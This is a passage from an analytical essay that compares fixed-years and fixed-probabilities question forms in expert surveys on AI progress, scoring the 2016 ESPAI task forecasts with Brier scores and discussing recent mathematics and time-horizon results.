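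Comparing one survey's mean with another's median can also suggest a disagreement that doesn't exist. The Forecasting Research Institute's post *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), which shares its title with the paper on the economic survey, gives economists' probability of the rapid scenario as 14%. That is the mean, while the median was 10%.

The form of the question is harder to find, because summaries seldom mention it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* does warn that framing can shift estimates for the same definition by 10 to 15 years. The gap for HLMI was even larger, at 17 years in both 2022 and 2023. If a source gives only a year, a reader can check the questionnaire for what respondents filled in (a date, a probability or a share of a panel) and any condition attached to it.

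A safe way to report LEAP's AGI forecast would be "In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median year of 2050 if that happens." This is clumsier than "experts expect AGI by 2050", but the short version suggests a chance of at least 50%, while the forecast implies roughly 40% (half of 80%).

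## What AI progress since 2016 says about which form was more accurate

A single forecast of a 30% chance can't be right or wrong, but an analyst can score a large set of forecasts, usually with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

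The 2016 ESPAI is the first round that allows a comparison of the two forms. Its fixed-years group gave probabilities for the following ten years, which ended in mid-2026. For the fixed-probabilities group, we have to estimate a ten-year probability from the median dates. That group's median dates for AI writing a good school history essay were seven years away for a 50% chance and 15 years away for a 90% chance. A straight line between those points gives 65% at ten years, compared with the fixed-years group's answer of 25%.

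AI Impacts published medians in both forms for all 32 narrow tasks. At ten years, the fixed-probabilities group gave a higher probability than the fixed-years group for 23 tasks, the same for five and a lower one for four. If we treat each group's medians as one forecaster's probabilities, their sum is the number of tasks that forecaster expected to be feasible by mid-2026. The sum is about 13 for the fixed-years group and about 18 for the fixed-probabilities group.

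### An early score for one form

The only published scoring of these forecasts appears to be a blog post by Levermore (2023) of Rethink Priorities. It covers only the fixed-probabilities form, because none of the dates in the other form had arrived by February 2023. Levermore judged that ten of the 32 tasks had become feasible, with a plausible range of seven to 15, and estimated that the surveyed researchers had expected about nine. The researchers' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21.

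Levermore also rescored the forecasts as if the researchers had expected every task to take longer or less time. Multiplying the waits by 1.2 gave a score of 0.25, and dividing them by 1.2 gave 0.24. With a factor of 1.5, both scores were worse still. This seems to favor the fixed-probabilities form, since researchers given the other form generally gave later forecasts.

The sharp drop in accuracy comes partly from the method, however. Levermore rounded each forecast down to the last probability whose date had passed. The median researcher gave a 50% chance of AI answering factual questions within five years, so the forecast counted as 50% at the 5.5-year cutoff. Multiplying the wait by 1.2 moves that date to six years, so the recorded probability falls to 10% and the squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.81. The error would have risen much less if the probabilities had been read from a smooth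 curve.

Levermore disputed that asking about fixed years consistently produces later forecasts. In a sample of ten tasks, Levermore counted five with later forecasts when people were asked about fixed years, three with the same forecast and two with earlier ones. But the five include transcription, for which the fixed-years group gave an earlier forecast, so the correct count is four later, three the same and three earlier. The sample also included none of the six tasks that the fixed-probabilities group considered 90% likely at exactly ten years, and the fixed-years group gave all six a lower probability.

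### Eight of the tasks in 2026

The table shows each group's ten-year probability for eight tasks. Each pair of squared errors starts with the fixed-years group.

| Task | Fixed-years group | Fixed-probabilities group | Feasible? | Squared errors if feasible | Squared errors if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer factual questions better than an expert | 50% | 90% | Yes | 0.25, 0.01 | – |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy room | 65% | 50% | Yes | 0.12, 0.25 | – |
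| Write a high-grade school history essay | 25% | 65% | Yes | 0.56, 0.12 | – |
| Prove theorems worthy of a top journal | 5% | 10% | Probably | 0.90, 0.81 | 0.00, 0.01 |
| Handle phone banking as well as a person | 40% | 90% | Unsettled | 0.36, 0.01 | 0.16, 0.81 |
| Fold laundry like a clothing store employee | 55% | 90% | Unsettled | 0.20, 0.01 | 0.30, 0.81 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players from screen video | 70% | 90% | Unsettled | 0.09, 0.01 | 0.49, 0.81 |
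| Beat the best Go players after no more games than they have played | 10% | 55% | Unsettled | 0.81, 0.20 | 0.01, 0.31 |

Levermore judged that the first two had already happened by February 2023, but that AI could not yet write the essay. Chatbots now routinely write good school essays.

The theorem question is harder to judge. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, people using AI have solved hundreds of long-standing open problems since September 2026. Most of these results came slightly after the ten-year mark, but the survey counted a task as feasible if a leading lab could do it in less than a year, so a result from the fall could mean the task was already feasible in mid-2026. The question also required AI to work autonomously and choose the theorems itself. Mathematicians had posed the famous problems long ago, and some proofs came from a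 person and a model working together, so a strict judge could still decide that AI had not met the milestone.

Levermore answered no for the last four tasks in 2023, and their wording makes them hard to settle now. A phone system has to do the job without annoying customers more than a human would. A robot that folds well but slowly doesn't count. The Go task requires a lab to try it with far fewer practice games than usual, and labs may have no reason to. Levermore points out that a task may be feasible even if no one has achieved it.

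### Why successes alone are a misleading test

On the ten tasks that Levermore counted as achieved, the fixed-probabilities group has a Brier score of 0.15 and the fixed-years group 0.26. This comparison is unfair because it includes only tasks that were achieved, so higher probabilities always score better, and a forecaster who answered 100% to everything would score perfectly. If none of the other 22 tasks were feasible, the fixed-years group would do better on those by 0.18 to 0.35.

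News coverage creates the same bias. Newspapers around the world report a famous proof, but they don't report that AI still can't beat novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of practice.

A fair comparison needs all 32 tasks, including the doubtful ones. The next table starts with Levermore's ten successes and adds the other tasks roughly in order of how easy they are to defend as such.

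| Tasks counted as feasible | Number | Fixed-years score | Fixed-probabilities score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levermore's ten | 10 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Also translation, school essays, theorems and the Putnam mathematics contest | 14 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Also reading aloud like a voice actor, recognizing an object from one picture, imitating a pop star's songs, and phone banking | 18 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Also laundry | 19 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
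| All the tasks | 32 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

The first row almost certainly understates what AI can do today, and the last overstates what anyone has shown. In the rows between them, a single household chore changes which form was more accurate. The third row is a reasonable guess about the present, and there the two forms are practically tied. Its total of 18 matches the total implied by the fixed-probabilities answers, but that group loses its advantage because it was confident about several of the wrong tasks.

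Some tasks affect the comparison much more than others. Suppose the fixed-years group gave a task probability *a* and the fixed-probabilities group gave it *b*. Changing the verdict from "not feasible" to "feasible" improves the second group's total squared error, relative to the first group's, by:

[(1 − *a*)² − (1 − *b*)²] − [*a*² − *b*²] = 2(*b* − *a*)

For phone banking, this is 2 × (0.90 − 0.40) = 1. For proving theorems, it is only 0.1, because both groups thought it very unlikely, so the decade's most impressive advance barely separates the two forms. A likelihood ratio favors the fixed-probabilities group more strongly, since that group gave theorem proving twice the probability that the other group did. But a ratio of two to one is weak evidence, equal to the evidence that a coin is two-headed rather than fair after a single toss lands heads.

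Neither group predicted very well which tasks AI would achieve first. Using the third row's count of 18 successes, the fixed-years group had given the successes an average probability of 43% and the failures 38%. The other group had given them 59% and 56%. Levermore found early signs of this in 2023, when AI was ahead of the forecasts in writing and coding but behind them in games and robotics. The researchers still did clearly better then than a random reshuffling of their own forecasts, which scored 0.31.

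The 32 tasks also amount to fewer than 32 independent tests, because large language models made several of them feasible at about the same time, so one unexpected advance is counted several times. Each median came from so few respondents that replacing a few of them could have changed the result.

### The mathematics forecast

In the fall of 2023, ESPAI respondents expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27 years, or around 2050. In the next round, in December 2024, the forecast was about 2054, roughly four years later, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

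OpenAI released a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's Claude model, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted it.

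The survey's respondents had therefore expected a wait about nine times as long as the real one. They had also expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to arrive three years before this mathematics milestone, but the milestone came first.

How bad a miss was it? A forecast with a median of 27 years still leaves some chance of an early success. At a constant hazard rate, the chance within three years is:

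1 − 0.5^(3/27) ≈ 7%

Todd, who has argued since early 2025 that AGI could arrive by 2030, had also given the milestone a 7% chance of happening by December 2027, an estimate he calls "woefully off". The surprise is more serious because respondents had put this task last among the survey's 39. One surprise among that many tasks wouldn't otherwise be remarkable.

The 27-year figure combines the two forms, so it doesn't show which group was closer. If the forecasts differed by a factor of two, as they did for HLMI in that round, the fixed-probabilities forecast might have been about 19 years and the fixed-years forecast about 38. The chances of success within three years would have been about 10% and 5%, respectively. The fixed-probabilities forecast would have been closer, but still 16 years too late.

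### Time horizons

The median expert in LEAP's spring 2026 wave expected the time horizon, the length of software task that the best AI model completes 80% of the time, to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year but not eight hours until 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours, already close to the year-end forecast, for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on May 8, before the survey closed.

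Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. If the horizon doubled every seven months, the pace implied by the experts' forecast for 2026, it would reach eight hours in about February 2027. Reaching eight hours only in 2030 would require a doubling time of 2.7 to 3.4 years. Many panelists probably answered before the May figure came out, but even starting from April's 1.5 hours, the doubling time would be about a year and a half to two years, still slower than the seven-month pace.

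The slowdown has not appeared so far. In October, Todd thought a horizon of about six hours by the end of 2026 was on track. A November 5 METR report found that AI development at Anthropic, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published report, so outsiders can't check how strong it is.

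In this case, both of the experts' answers look too cautious, but the one that named a year looks much worse. This complicates the idea that fixed dates make forecasts too late. However, the fixed-date question asked for a number of hours rather than a probability, so it isn't a direct test of the fixed-years form.

### The wider record

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that most had underestimated the pace of progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, while AI experts did better. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Advances they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

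Some forecasts were much too low. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Models had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd also forecast 23% on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% a year before then. Both forecasts were higher than most people's. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion in July.

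Not every development has come earlier than forecast. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies may turn out too high. Most forecasters also expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

Short-range forecasts have done better too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared median forecasts for several benchmarks with that year's results. For FrontierMath, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The median was also about right for RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, and fairly close for a test of fixing software problems. For OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was the clear miss, with a median forecast 20 percentage points too low.

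These forecasters did well on the same mathematics test on which Todd later underestimated progress, so we can't correct every forecast by assuming it is too low. Todd gives two reasons for the longer-range misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and Todd's forecasts often fell between the faster and slower trends. Todd also underestimated how quickly scores rise once they start moving. Going from 2% to 4% on a test can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a small early gain may come shortly before a large one.

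Neither reason depends on the form of the question, because people can underestimate a trend whether they forecast a date, a probability or a test score.

### From tasks to AGI

If researchers generally underestimate the speed of AI progress, the form that produces earlier answers will tend to be more accurate, which is a practical reason to give it some extra weight. Its accuracy doesn't show that it measures researchers' beliefs more faithfully, because a bias toward early answers could cancel out their underestimate of progress.

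A question form can distort researchers' views and still produce the better forecast. For example, researchers might believe HLMI is 40 years away but write 20 because the question asks them to name a date. Their answer would be more accurate than their belief if HLMI arrived after 15 years, but less accurate if it arrived after 60. The 2016 tasks show some of this pattern. The fixed-probabilities group did better where AI beat expectations and worse where it fell short, as we would expect if that group were simply more optimistic and neither group knew more.

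Results on individual tasks may also be weak evidence about HLMI. Levermore found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast well in the short term also do so over decades. HLMI requires machines to do *every* task, so its date depends on whichever takes longest, and early success in mathematics doesn't make a robot that can wire a house arrive any sooner. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that this ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. But the article also notes that this kind of skill might help to improve AI itself, in which case the mathematics would be an early sign of faster progress everywhere.

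The forecasts of HLMI itself will take a long time to score. In 2016, the fixed-years group gave it a 1% chance of arriving within ten years, while the fixed-probabilities group's dates imply about 7%. HLMI had not arrived by mid-2026, which favors the fixed-years form by only 99 to 93. The 2023 forecasts for 2033 differ more, at 10% for fixed years and about 23% for fixed probabilities. If HLMI arrives by then, the fixed-probabilities form will be favored by 2.3 to one, and if it doesn't, the fixed-years form will be favored by less than 1.2 to one.
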